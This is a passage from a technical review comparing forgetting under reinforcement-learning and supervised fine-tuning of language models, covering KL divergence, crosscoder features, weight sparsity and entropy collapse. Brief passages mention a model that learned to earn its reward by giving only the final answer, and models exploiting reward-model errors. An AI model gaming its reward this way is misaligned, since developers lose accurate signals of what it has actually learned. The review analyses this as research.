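The last term is 0.80 here for any $q$. The first term is zero only if $q$ keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. The teacher's fixed preference for C adds $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ without improving accuracy.

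Shenfeld and colleagues show that policy gradient training can be viewed as repeatedly reweighting the model's current answers towards the correct ones and then fitting the network to the result. They prove that this process converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. They assume that the set of possible answers is finite, that the reward is 0 or 1, and that $\pi_0$ gives every answer some probability. They also assume that the policies the network can represent include one that is always correct and form an exponential family, as they would if every answer had its own adjustable score. Finally, they assume that the fitting step is close to exact.

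Real networks violate the assumption about exponential families, as the researchers acknowledge, because answers share weights, so a change that favours B may also affect C or an unrelated question. The fitting assumption is also doubtful, since an ordinary gradient step moves the policy only a small part of the way to a full fit. In the example, even if each answer has its own score, small policy gradient steps initially raise B's score twice as fast as C's, because the model samples B twice as often. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, B is more than 15 times as likely as C, instead of twice. The KL divergence is then about 1.0, so the policy is still much closer to the original than the teacher is, but it rarely produces C, which is also correct.

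The theorem and the forgetting law also measure KL in opposite directions. $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ is infinite if the trained model gives zero probability to an answer that the original model sometimes gave. If both trained policies in the table instead spread 1% of their probability over all the other answers, in their original proportions, the divergences are 1.85 and 3.49. Both directions rank the policies the same way here, but in a real network they could favour different solutions.

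### Whose answers the model learns from

RL might cause less forgetting than imitation because the model learns from its own answers, or because most RL methods also make wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two explanations by comparing four methods on the chemistry task.

| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled from the model during training | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
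| Fixed in advance, from other models | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

1–0 Reinforce, which amounts to SFT on correct answers the model has just produced, behaved like GRPO. SimPO, which trains the model to prefer fixed correct answers over fixed wrong ones, behaved like SFT. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than the presence of negative examples. Reward still played a part, since it determined which answers the model learned from.

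Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using four Llama and Qwen models and three target tasks. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, SFT on a larger Llama model's answers raised the MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered the average on other tasks by 38.5. GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss elsewhere. SFT sometimes improved the target task more than GRPO did, but with greater losses on other tasks. On instruction following, SFT led to a gain of 25.2 points and a drop of 27.8 on other tasks, compared with a gain of 18.4 and a drop of 3.4 for GRPO. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following.

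Their most revealing experiment used an intermediate method. They sampled five answers per prompt from the original model, discarded the wrong ones, and ran SFT on the rest for two epochs (passes through the data). The remaining answers were a sample from the reweighted distribution in the table above, which is the always-correct distribution closest to the original model. By the logic of *RL's Razor*, this should have worked very well, but it caused severe forgetting.

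A likely reason is that the stored answers stay the same as the model changes. With fresh samples and rewards of 1 or 0, the average policy gradient is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_{y \in S}\pi_\theta(y),$$

which is the gradient of the model's success rate. Once the model always succeeds, the gradient is zero and training stops changing it. SFT on a stored answer keeps raising the probability of that exact wording until it reaches 1. If the stored sample for the example question happened to be B, SFT would keep pushing towards B alone, even after the model had stopped giving wrong answers.

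When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of every epoch, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reached about the same target accuracy or higher, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from an RL run forgot only slightly more than RL. Developers may get most of the benefit of fresh answers without generating them at every step.

These experiments also weaken the KL account. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, though the researchers estimated each divergence from only 100 examples. When a small Qwen model learned MMLU, SFT on its own stored answers produced a smaller KL divergence than SFT on the larger model's answers (3.0 against 9.2) but slightly more forgetting (14.0 points against 11.9). KL divergence evidently helps predict forgetting, but it is a poor way to choose between two kinds of SFT.

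### Can a mode-seeking objective preserve more?

There is a textbook reason to expect the opposite result. If $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy for the new task, SFT on its answers minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, which heavily penalises the model for assigning low probability to any answer $\pi^*$ might give. RL with a KL penalty minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which lets the model concentrate on one cluster of good answers, or mode, and drop the others. This second objective, called mode-seeking, sounds more likely to make the model lose old knowledge.

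Chen and colleagues examined this with a simulation in which the ideal policy has two humps, an old one representing existing knowledge and a new one representing the target task. When the model was a single bell curve over the old hump, it could reach the new hump only by moving away from the old one. By the time its overlap with the new hump had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old hump had fallen by 0.64 under SFT and 0.70 under RL. RL therefore forgot slightly more than SFT in this case, which matches the textbook expectation.

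The result reversed when the model had two bell curves, with one already near the old hump. SFT's overlap with the old hump fell by 0.12, whereas RL moved the spare curve to the new hump and left the other largely in place. All of SFT's training samples came from the new hump, so it could lower its loss by moving probability out of the old one. Lowering SFT's learning rate prevented the forgetting, but then SFT didn't reach the new hump. RL also began to forget when the new hump was farther away.

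The simulation shows that mode-seeking training can preserve old behaviour if the model already has something close to the new behaviour. That condition plausibly holds for a chat model learning mathematics, but is less likely to hold for entirely new skills. However, each bell curve in the simulation has its own mean and width, so moving one doesn't change the shape of the other. A language model uses the same weights for many tasks, and a theory of forgetting mainly has to explain the interference this causes.

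### The reward-variance explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, offer a rival explanation based on the size of the updates. They trained a vision-language model on seven picture-question tasks in sequence. After the last task, accuracy had fallen from each task's best score by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a general exam benchmark, the score fell from 47.5 to 30.6 with SFT but rose to 48.3 with GRPO.

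To explain this, they define the forgetting risk of an update $g$ as $g^\top F g$. The matrix $F$ gives more weight to changes in the parameters that old tasks are most sensitive to. Under some assumptions, they derive

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{risk of an RL update}] \approx \text{Var}(r)\times(\text{risk of an SFT update}).$$

For a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate $p$, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$. This is at most 0.25, and only 0.09 at a success rate of 90%, so RL updates should change the model much less than imitation updates do.

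The derivation uses advantages that aren't divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, but GRPO does divide by it, which cancels the variance. In the earlier example with 4 correct answers out of 16, the mean square of GRPO's advantages is $0.25 \times 1.73^2 + 0.75 \times 0.58^2 \approx 1$. The derivation therefore doesn't explain why GRPO in particular forgets so little. It also compares single updates, and a method with gentler updates may need more of them to learn the same amount.

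Chen and colleagues replied with an experiment on REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method with no advantage estimate. When Llama 3.1 8B learned MMLU, REINFORCE gained 8.6 points without lowering the average on other tasks, whereas SFT gained 11.1 points but lowered that average by 38.5. This is good evidence that low forgetting doesn't require a particular advantage estimate. Advantages may still help somewhat. On instruction following, REINFORCE and GRPO gained almost the same amount (17.8 and 18.4 points), but other tasks fell by 7.7 points with REINFORCE and by 3.4 with GRPO.

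The measurements by Lai and colleagues also exaggerate the gap between methods. SFT had ten times the learning rate of RL, and RL learned less on some tasks. On questions about medical images, for example, the final scores were 62.2 for SFT and 41.3 for GRPO. SFT may have forgotten more partly because it learned more.

### What happens outside mathematics

The same question arises when a company trains a model heavily on mathematics and then deploys it for other tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) first tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. Models trained with RL carried their gains over to other tasks more reliably than models trained with SFT, which often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. But the models also differed in data and size, so the training method may not account for the whole difference.

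The researchers then trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one to imitate correct solutions from a larger Qwen model, including its long reasoning, and the other with GRPO, using a reward for correct answers. Each score below is an average over four benchmarks.

| Tasks | Original | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
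| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

SFT helped with other reasoning tasks, so the model had not simply memorised mathematics, but it harmed performance on tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation. The models' word choices suggest why. Huan and colleagues asked both models for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets, then checked which words would have ranked differently under the original model. The RL model had 14 such words, most relevant to the request. The SFT model had 158, including "Hmm", "Alternatively" and several repetitions of "Wait".

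The SFT model reasoned about an email as if it were a mathematics problem. At least part of the lost score may therefore be due to suppression, where a habit acquired in training interferes with a skill the model still has. One measurement of the representations fits this reading. The researchers summarised each layer by its two main directions of variation and measured how far the average activation had moved. On non-reasoning inputs, the shifts were almost the same, 36.9 for RL and 38.2 for SFT, although the models' scores differed by 32 points. A two-direction summary could easily miss the loss of a particular concept, but it does not show much greater damage to the representation as a whole under SFT.

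### Learning from the model's own answers without a reward

On-policy distillation makes it possible to separate reward from the source of the data. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model supplies its probabilities for the next token at each point in that answer. The student then moves its own probabilities towards the teacher's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

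where $q$ is the teacher. The data are the student's own, but the target is a prediction and needs no reward.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives the question and an expert's example answer, while the student receives only the question. On a tool-use task, the model solved 42% of problems without an example and all of them with one. The teacher stayed fairly close to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT on the same examples.

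Models trained with this method learned each of three skills better than models trained with SFT, and they forgot much less. When one model learned the three skills in sequence, it kept the earlier ones, whereas with SFT each skill declined once training moved to the next. So the benefit did not depend on reward. It probably doesn't depend on mode-seeking at each token either, because the researchers found that the opposite KL direction, $D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, worked best in practice when they applied it to the student's own answers.

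On tool use, training on answers the teacher had written in advance gave worse results than training on the student's own answers with the same teacher. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a matching result for forgetting. It uses a variant, also described in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), in which the teacher sees feedback such as error messages instead of an expert's answer. On a programming benchmark, this variant balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, while SFT on the teacher's answers learned less and forgot more.

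Self-distillation did worse than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with a 3-billion-parameter model, which learned too little from the examples in its prompt to be a useful teacher. Self-distillation also took about four times as long as SFT, did not eliminate forgetting, and had difficulty turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length.

The clearest evidence that on-policy data are not sufficient comes from Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*. They trained five Qwen base models on mathematics and confirmed that RLVR improves mathematics with little or no forgetting. They then used the trained models as teachers for fresh copies of the same base model. Every student learned from its own answers. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the changes in average accuracy, in percentage points, were:

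| Training | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +16.0 | −2.8 |
| RLVR | +14.1 | +0.8 |
| Distillation from the SFT model | +13.0 | −4.1 |
| Distillation from the RLVR model | +14.2 | +0.8 |

The student of the SFT model forgot more than its teacher had. In three other Qwen models, such students forgot somewhat less than their teachers, but always more than students of RLVR models. The teacher provides the corrections to the student's own answers, so the student can learn any unhelpful behaviors the teacher acquired from SFT.

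Xu and colleagues also found cases that don't fit the forgetting law in *RL's Razor*. They measured changes in next-token probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned from Qwen3-8B-Base, a different pretrained model, its predictions on mathematics changed by 0.006, compared with 0.041 under RLVR. But its predictions on other tasks changed about three times as much as under RLVR, and its accuracy on those tasks fell by 2.7 points, while RLVR caused no loss.

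Across all the methods, changes on the other tasks tracked forgetting more consistently than changes on mathematics did. This is not very surprising, because the researchers measured those changes on the same benchmarks they used to measure forgetting. It also makes the law much less convenient, because developers who want to know whether training on mathematics has altered a model's response to harmful requests may have to test it on harmful requests.

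## What reward training changes inside a language model

Benchmark scores can show that a model has kept a skill, but not whether it still uses the same internal features. The crosscoders used by Shi and colleagues and the fixed feature dictionary used by Du and colleagues show those features more directly.

### Features that appear and disappear

Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the 47,000 mathematics problems that Huan and colleagues assembled. They trained the RL version of each model using GRPO, with a reward for correct final answers and no KL penalty. They trained the SFT version to imitate correct solutions from a larger Qwen model, including the full reasoning.

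| Model and test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (MATH500) | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science questions (SciQ) | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics (MATH500) | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, science questions (SciQ) | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 |

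The 7B model learned similar amounts of mathematics from SFT and RL, but SFT lowered its score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, by 47.5 points, while RL lowered it by 1.5. Before training, the 4B model did no better on CommonsenseQA than guessing among the five options. Mathematics problems teach little everyday knowledge, so RL probably helped the 4B model use knowledge it already had.

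The crosscoders covered the middle layer of each model. After both kinds of training, most features had a normalised relative norm near 0.5, meaning the original and tuned models shared them. But SFT also produced many features with values above 0.8, which belonged mostly to the tuned model, and a noticeable number near 0, which belonged almost entirely to the original. RL produced few of either. The pattern also held in Llama 3.1 8B and in the crosscoder that handled the base, SFT and RL models together.

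Several factors could have inflated this gap. The SFT learning rate was 50 times the RL learning rate. Half of the crosscoders' training text was reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, which resembles what the SFT models had learned to imitate, so the crosscoders were likely to find features for that style. The sparsity penalty can also produce extreme values by itself, so a value near 0 justifies checking for a lost concept with a probe but does not prove the loss.

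Shi and colleagues also compared five checkpoints from each run. The 50 most distinctive SFT features changed little between checkpoints, while the top 50 in RL kept changing until late in training. They interpret the changes in RL as continuing reorganisation. However, RL had few strongly distinctive features, so its top 50 may have included many near-ties whose order changed easily. Each checkpoint also had its own crosscoder, so feature numbers may not match between checkpoints.

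### Turning the features off and on

The researchers then looked for features that help RL models do better outside mathematics. For each of five question-answering tasks, they selected the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They then found the features that were more active in the RL model at the last token and kept those that appeared on all five tasks, which left 50 features in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B model.

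When Shi and colleagues set these features to zero in the RL models, accuracy on the selected questions fell by 14 to 46 points, depending on the model and task. When they set the same features to a high value in the base models, accuracy rose by 12.5 to 55.6 points. The effects extended to two tasks they had not used to find the features. On LogiQA, a logic test, accuracy fell by about 24 points in the RL models and rose by about the same amount in the base models. They conclude that the base models had the necessary knowledge but did not normally activate it.

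These numbers are hard to interpret because the questions were chosen so that the RL model started at 100% and the base model at 0%. Any disturbance that changed some answers could only lower the RL model's score and raise the base model's. If a disturbance made the base model choose at random among four options, it would score 25%. Several of the gains are well above that, including 36 points on both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA for the 4B model, but others are below it. Shi and colleagues don't report a control with randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the effect depends on these specific features. They also don't report how the interventions affected questions that the base model already answered correctly.

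### One dictionary through an RL run

Du and colleagues used a smaller main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and saved 13 checkpoints over 600 steps of GRPO. About ten of the dictionary's 12,288 features accounted for most of the change. The sets of active features at the start and end had an overlap of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical sets. The changes were also concentrated near the output. In separate dictionaries for different depths, the largest change in a feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, the main layer they studied in this 28-layer model.

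The features that rose most were active on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the edges of formulas and the start of new reasoning steps. Features for connecting text and for the things and units in a problem fell. Their average could fall because the model mentions apples or kilograms less often, even if it still has those concepts. In a related base model, some of the suppressed features were no loss, since they were active on garbled characters, stray code and endless blank lines.

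The reward explains much of this pattern. It required a correct answer inside a particular wrapper, which the original model rarely used. Du and colleagues therefore scored each answer in two ways. Strict accuracy required both a correct answer and the wrapper, while lenient accuracy ignored formatting.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Used the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
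| Original, with amplified features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

If the original model had wrapped every answer, its strict accuracy would have risen from 5% to 27.5% without any improvement in mathematics. Steering the original model by adding the directions of the amplified features to its activations reproduced most of the measured gain (second row). Adding random directions did not have the same effect, and steering at twice the strength reduced strict accuracy to zero. The differences in lenient accuracy are within the margin of error, so the short run provides little evidence of better reasoning.

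The researchers also measured drift where changes in formatting are easier to detect. They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer, in a layer close to the output, where one would expect the model to be preparing the next few tokens. This measurement could more easily miss a change in how the model represents the middle of a difficult argument.

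### What the base model could already do

Du and colleagues also asked whether RL lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. Using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they found 29 school mathematics problems that the RL model got right but the base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model. Of these answers, 23.5% were correct, and every problem had at least one correct answer.

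Few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt, gives similar but less complete results. On GSM8K, the set of school problems, it raised the base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the RL model's 76.0% without examples. On the harder MATH-500, it raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, only about a third of the gain from RL, which reached 61.4%.

A longer run did improve reasoning somewhat. Progress in the short run had levelled off because the learning rate was scheduled to fall. Restarting from that point with a constant learning rate and training for 2,000 more steps brought lenient accuracy to 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the original model in the same evaluation, and the model wrapped 98.3% of its answers. The reported percentages fit a test of 120 problems. If so, the trained model solved 13 more problems than the original, and chance may account for part of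 that gain.

The researchers identified another set of features that seems to matter for arithmetic itself. Removing these features from the RL model lowered lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. Scores on tests of general knowledge and logic barely changed. But activating the arithmetic features in the base model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 points gained through RL. The features stayed active throughout an answer in the RL model but faded in the base model. This suggests that RL changed how long the model sustains a computation, which adding a constant vector to its activations may not reproduce.

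The dictionary left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained, so a concept could change a lot in that half without any tracked feature showing it. The formatting pattern also appeared in 3B and 7B models, but experiments that removed features from those models were inconclusive. Both feature studies trained models on mathematics, and neither tested whether a concept unrelated to the reward survived.

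### Do only a few weights change?

A different explanation for RL's mild effects is that it leaves most of a model's weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after training and found that RL had changed only about 5 to 30% of the weights, while SFT had changed 85 to 94%. When they repeated RL training on only the weights that had changed the first time, they got nearly the same model. They suggest that changing fewer weights could be why RL preserves more of what a model knew than SFT does.

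In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues attributed this sparsity to rounding. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, a number format with about two to three significant digits. An update changes the stored value of a weight $w$ only if it is larger than roughly

$$|\Delta w| \approx \frac{|w|}{256}.$$

For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. With a typical RL learning rate of 0.000003, reaching that threshold takes around 26 steps in the same direction. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained with the more precise float32 format, performance was identical and the sparsity disappeared.

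Later measurements support their explanation. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *SparseRL-Sync* that each step of GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter model changed 99.5% of the weights in float32 but only 0.6% in bfloat16.

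Rounding in a single step can't fully explain why weights look unchanged after a whole run, because training software often keeps a float32 copy of the weights, where small updates accumulate until they cross the threshold. A weight that still looks unchanged after hundreds of steps must have received updates that were very small for its size or that largely cancelled out. The source of the training answers, which strongly affected forgetting, also seems to affect how many weights change. In experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, SFT on a model's own correct answers left 69 to 91% of the weights unchanged, compared with only about 7% for preference training on unfamiliar answers. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made almost no difference to the share of unchanged weights.

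Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, accept that rounding exaggerates the sparsity but argue that RL also concentrates its changes in certain weights. They compared five models that different teams had trained with RL from the same starting model. The sets of changed weights overlapped by about 0.55 to 0.60, against 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. Visible changes tended to miss "principal" weights, which are the largest entries in a simplified version of each weight matrix that keeps only its strongest directions.

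Part of this preference could come from rounding. A smaller update is enough to change a small weight after rounding, so the same update is more likely to show up in small weights than in large ones. Zhu and colleagues also rotated some layers without changing the network's function, and found that the overlap in those layers fell to chance. They take this as causal evidence that the pretrained structure steers the updates. But rotation also changes which weights are small, so we would expect a similar fall from rounding alone.

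Their comparison of singular values is harder to explain away, because it doesn't involve counting changed weights. RL left the singular values of each weight matrix almost unchanged and barely rotated its strongest directions. SFT changed both much more, including in a pair of 14-billion-parameter models with similar mathematics scores. This is good evidence that RL makes gentler changes to the weights. It is still unclear whether the cause is the reward, the data or the smaller learning rates that RL typically uses.

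The number of changed weights is a poor predictor of whether a concept survives. Suppose a neuron takes a weighted sum of 4,096 inputs of size 1, and every weight changes by 0.00001 in the direction that increases the sum. Each change might be too small to show up in bfloat16, but in float32 the neuron's output would rise by 0.04. Conversely, a large change to a few weights might leave a concept intact. This may be one reason weight change was a weak predictor of forgetting in *RL's Razor*.

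RL runs from the same starting model often change the same weights, but they can change them in unrelated directions. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the updates of two RL models were nearly orthogonal in every layer. So even if one run leaves a concept intact, the next one may not.

### Entropy collapse and pass@k

Most of these runs lasted a few hundred steps. Over longer runs, a common worry is entropy collapse, in which the model becomes so sure of its favourite answers that it stops trying others. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability:

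$$H = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y).$$

Two equally likely answers have an entropy of 0.69, which falls to 0.06 if the probability of one rises to 99%. RL tends to lower entropy because it mostly reinforces correct answers that the model was already likely to give.

Researchers often measure the resulting loss of variety with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability $p$,

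$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and another on 5%. After RL, it solves the first on 95% of attempts and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 17.5% to 47.5%, but average pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds, falls from 98% to 50%. The model is more useful to someone who asks once, but it can now solve only one of the two problems.

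*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found this pattern in RLVR, with higher pass@1 and lower pass@k. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) attributes it to interference between problems. Because the model learns from its own samples, the problems it already solves receive most of the reinforcement, and the resulting updates can make other problems harder to solve. Du and colleagues cite evidence on both sides, including ProRL, a long training run that reportedly extended the range of problems a model could solve. The 29 problems don't settle the question, because RL had fixed all of them. Detecting narrowing would require looking for problems that only the base model can solve.

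### Problems solved and then lost

Qin and colleagues studied this kind of loss within a single run. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text. The model solved about 500 of the test problems at some point, but late in the run it answered about 190 of these incorrectly. They call this gain and loss of solved problems correct-set turnover. Much of it did not show in average accuracy, because newly solved problems offset the lost ones.

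GRPO can't directly prevent these losses, because problems that the model always solves contribute no reward gradient. Updates from other problems can make the model drift until it starts getting the solved ones wrong. A concept that the reward doesn't measure can be lost in much the same way, but its decline never produces a corrective gradient.

The count of 190 overstates how much the model forgot. A problem that the model solves 20% of the time has a 99% chance of being solved at least once in 20 tests, and after that it will usually count as lost, even if the model never changes. Chance affects another reported figure in the same way. In 1,275 reviews of problems that the model had previously answered correctly every time, 269 (21%) included at least one wrong answer. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, it has a two-in-three chance of getting all eight samples right on the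 first check, and then a one-in-three chance of getting at least one wrong on the next.

The comparison with the proposed remedy, ReMind, is more convincing. ReMind keeps a queue of mastered problems and brings some of them back for fresh attempts, which made up about 2% of the training prompts. The average score on eight benchmarks rose from 60.25 with ordinary GRPO to 64.06, and the number of lost problems fell from about 190 to 155. Among 292 problems that the original model solved at most half the time, the share completely lost after training fell from 11.0% to 6.8%. Randomly revisiting problems the model had already seen gave a benchmark score of 62.92, so most of the gain didn't depend on tracking which problems had regressed.

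Entropy also fell under GRPO as losses increased, but partly recovered with ReMind. This fits a link between narrowing and forgetting, but the experiment did not vary entropy independently, so it can't show which caused the other.

### Is this plasticity loss?

A language model can stop improving because it has run out of useful examples, which can look like a loss of plasticity. GRPO learns nothing from a group of samples that are all correct or all wrong. If the model solves a problem 99% of the time, a group of eight samples has only an 8% chance of including a mistake. If it solves a problem one time in a thousand, the group has a 0.8% chance of including a success. As entropy falls, more problems move towards these extremes, and learning slows even if the network could still learn well from other data.

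The experiments so far mostly support this kind of explanation over damage to the network. The model that Du and colleagues studied resumed learning when they restored the learning rate. In experiments by Qin and colleagues, retention improved again when forgotten problems returned to training. A model with severe plasticity loss would have struggled to relearn them. Du and colleagues also describe a run that seemed to collapse, with responses to the training problems shrinking from 205 tokens to 9. The model had learned to earn the reward by giving only the final answer, and it still wrote solutions of normal length to other problems.

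Language models also have some protection that the Atari and robot agents lacked, because GRPO has no self-generated value targets and pretraining supplies rich features. The published ProRL model trained for more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, puzzles and instructions. Zhu and colleagues found that about 62% of its bfloat16 weights had changed, compared with roughly 46 to 55% in shorter runs from the same starting model. Its weight matrices still had nearly the same singular values. This is reassuring, but those values don't measure the rank of the activations or how fast the model could learn something new.

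ProRL also used reference resets, which periodically replace the frozen reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. Without them, a KL penalty increasingly limits further progress as the model moves away from its starting point. The resets let training continue, but the penalty no longer ties the model to its original behaviour. They leave the weights of the model in training unchanged, unlike the resets that restored plasticity in robot agents, which replaced the network's weights and kept its past experience.

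Language models can lose plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes an earlier demonstration of severe loss in a GPT-style model, though that model had fewer than a million parameters and was trained on synthetic text. In continuous control, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that the spread of a PPO agent's actions had a significant effect on how much plasticity it lost. For the bell-shaped policies they studied, the spread determines the entropy, so a narrow policy could affect the network as well as the variety of its data. This effect may not carry over to language models, which choose among separate tokens and start from pretrained weights.

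A model may learn slowly late in a long RL run because its network is damaged or because its low-entropy samples contain too few useful examples. Researchers could distinguish these causes by using SFT to train an early and a late checkpoint on the same examples of an unfamiliar task. If the late checkpoint learned much more slowly, low entropy in its own samples could not be the reason.

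## Penalties for moving away from the original model

If the reward doesn't depend on a concept, the reward gradient won't repair damage to it. Developers can add an anchor, a term in the objective that penalizes the model for moving away from a frozen copy of itself. An anchor can apply to the model's outputs, weights or internal features. For outputs and features, developers must also choose the inputs on which to compare the two models, and this choice often determines which skills the model keeps.

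### The KL penalty in RLHF

The standard way to keep a model close to the original in RLHF is a KL penalty, $\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Training software usually estimates it from the answers the model has just written. The penalty applies to every token, not only at the end of the answer. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty for each token is approximately $\beta\ln(p/q)$, where $p$ is the probability the current model gave the token and $q$ is the reference model's probability for it. With $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.3$, the penalty is $0.69\beta$.

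Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, derives the policy that maximises reward minus penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Consider again the model that answers A, B, C or D with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, where B and C are correct and earn a reward of 1. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy is right 69% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is right more than 99.9% of the time. In both cases B stays twice as likely as C, as in the original model. Without a penalty, the trained model had rarely produced C.

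At the $\beta$ of 0.005 that Elcock and colleagues used, the best policy multiplies a correct answer's probability by about $10^{87}$ relative to a wrong one's. A penalty this weak hardly limits that policy's accuracy. It mainly affects which answers the policy favors among those that earn the same reward.

The penalty applies only to the prompts in the reward training data. If they are all mathematics problems, a model could start answering requests for a nerve agent without being penalized, as long as its mathematics answers stayed the same. The penalty might still help indirectly, by limiting changes to weights that both tasks use. It also doesn't penalize internal changes that leave the mathematics answers the same, whether they are a harmless rotation of the activations or the complete loss of a concept of harm. If the prompts included both harmful and harmless requests, and the penalty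 kept the answers to both unchanged, the model would still have to distinguish them somehow.

Even on the training prompts, the penalty only weakly discourages the model from losing valid answers that the reference model would have given. *ARMOR* (2026) describes this direction of KL as penalizing answers that are unlikely under the reference model, but not the loss of valid ones. It does penalize that loss slightly. If the model stops using a style of answer that the reference used 10% of the time and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is only $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$. The divergence in the opposite direction would be infinite.

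Developers introduced the penalty mainly to stop models from exploiting errors in a reward model, not to preserve concepts. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge", because it limits how far training on a flawed reward can move the model but doesn't correct the reward. Programs that check answers are harder to exploit than reward models, and many recent RLVR recipes have dropped the penalty. Lambert's examples include the recipes for GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3. For TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, he and his colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set $\beta$ to 0.

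These recipes still limit how far the model can move from the version that generated the latest answers, but that version changes during training, like the anchor in PFO.

### Game agents that forget what they stop visiting

The clearest evidence on where to apply an anchor comes from game and robot agents that already had useful skills when reward training began. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) divides a task into states the agent meets early and states it can reach only after mastering the early ones. An agent may start out good at the later states but lose that skill while practising the early ones.

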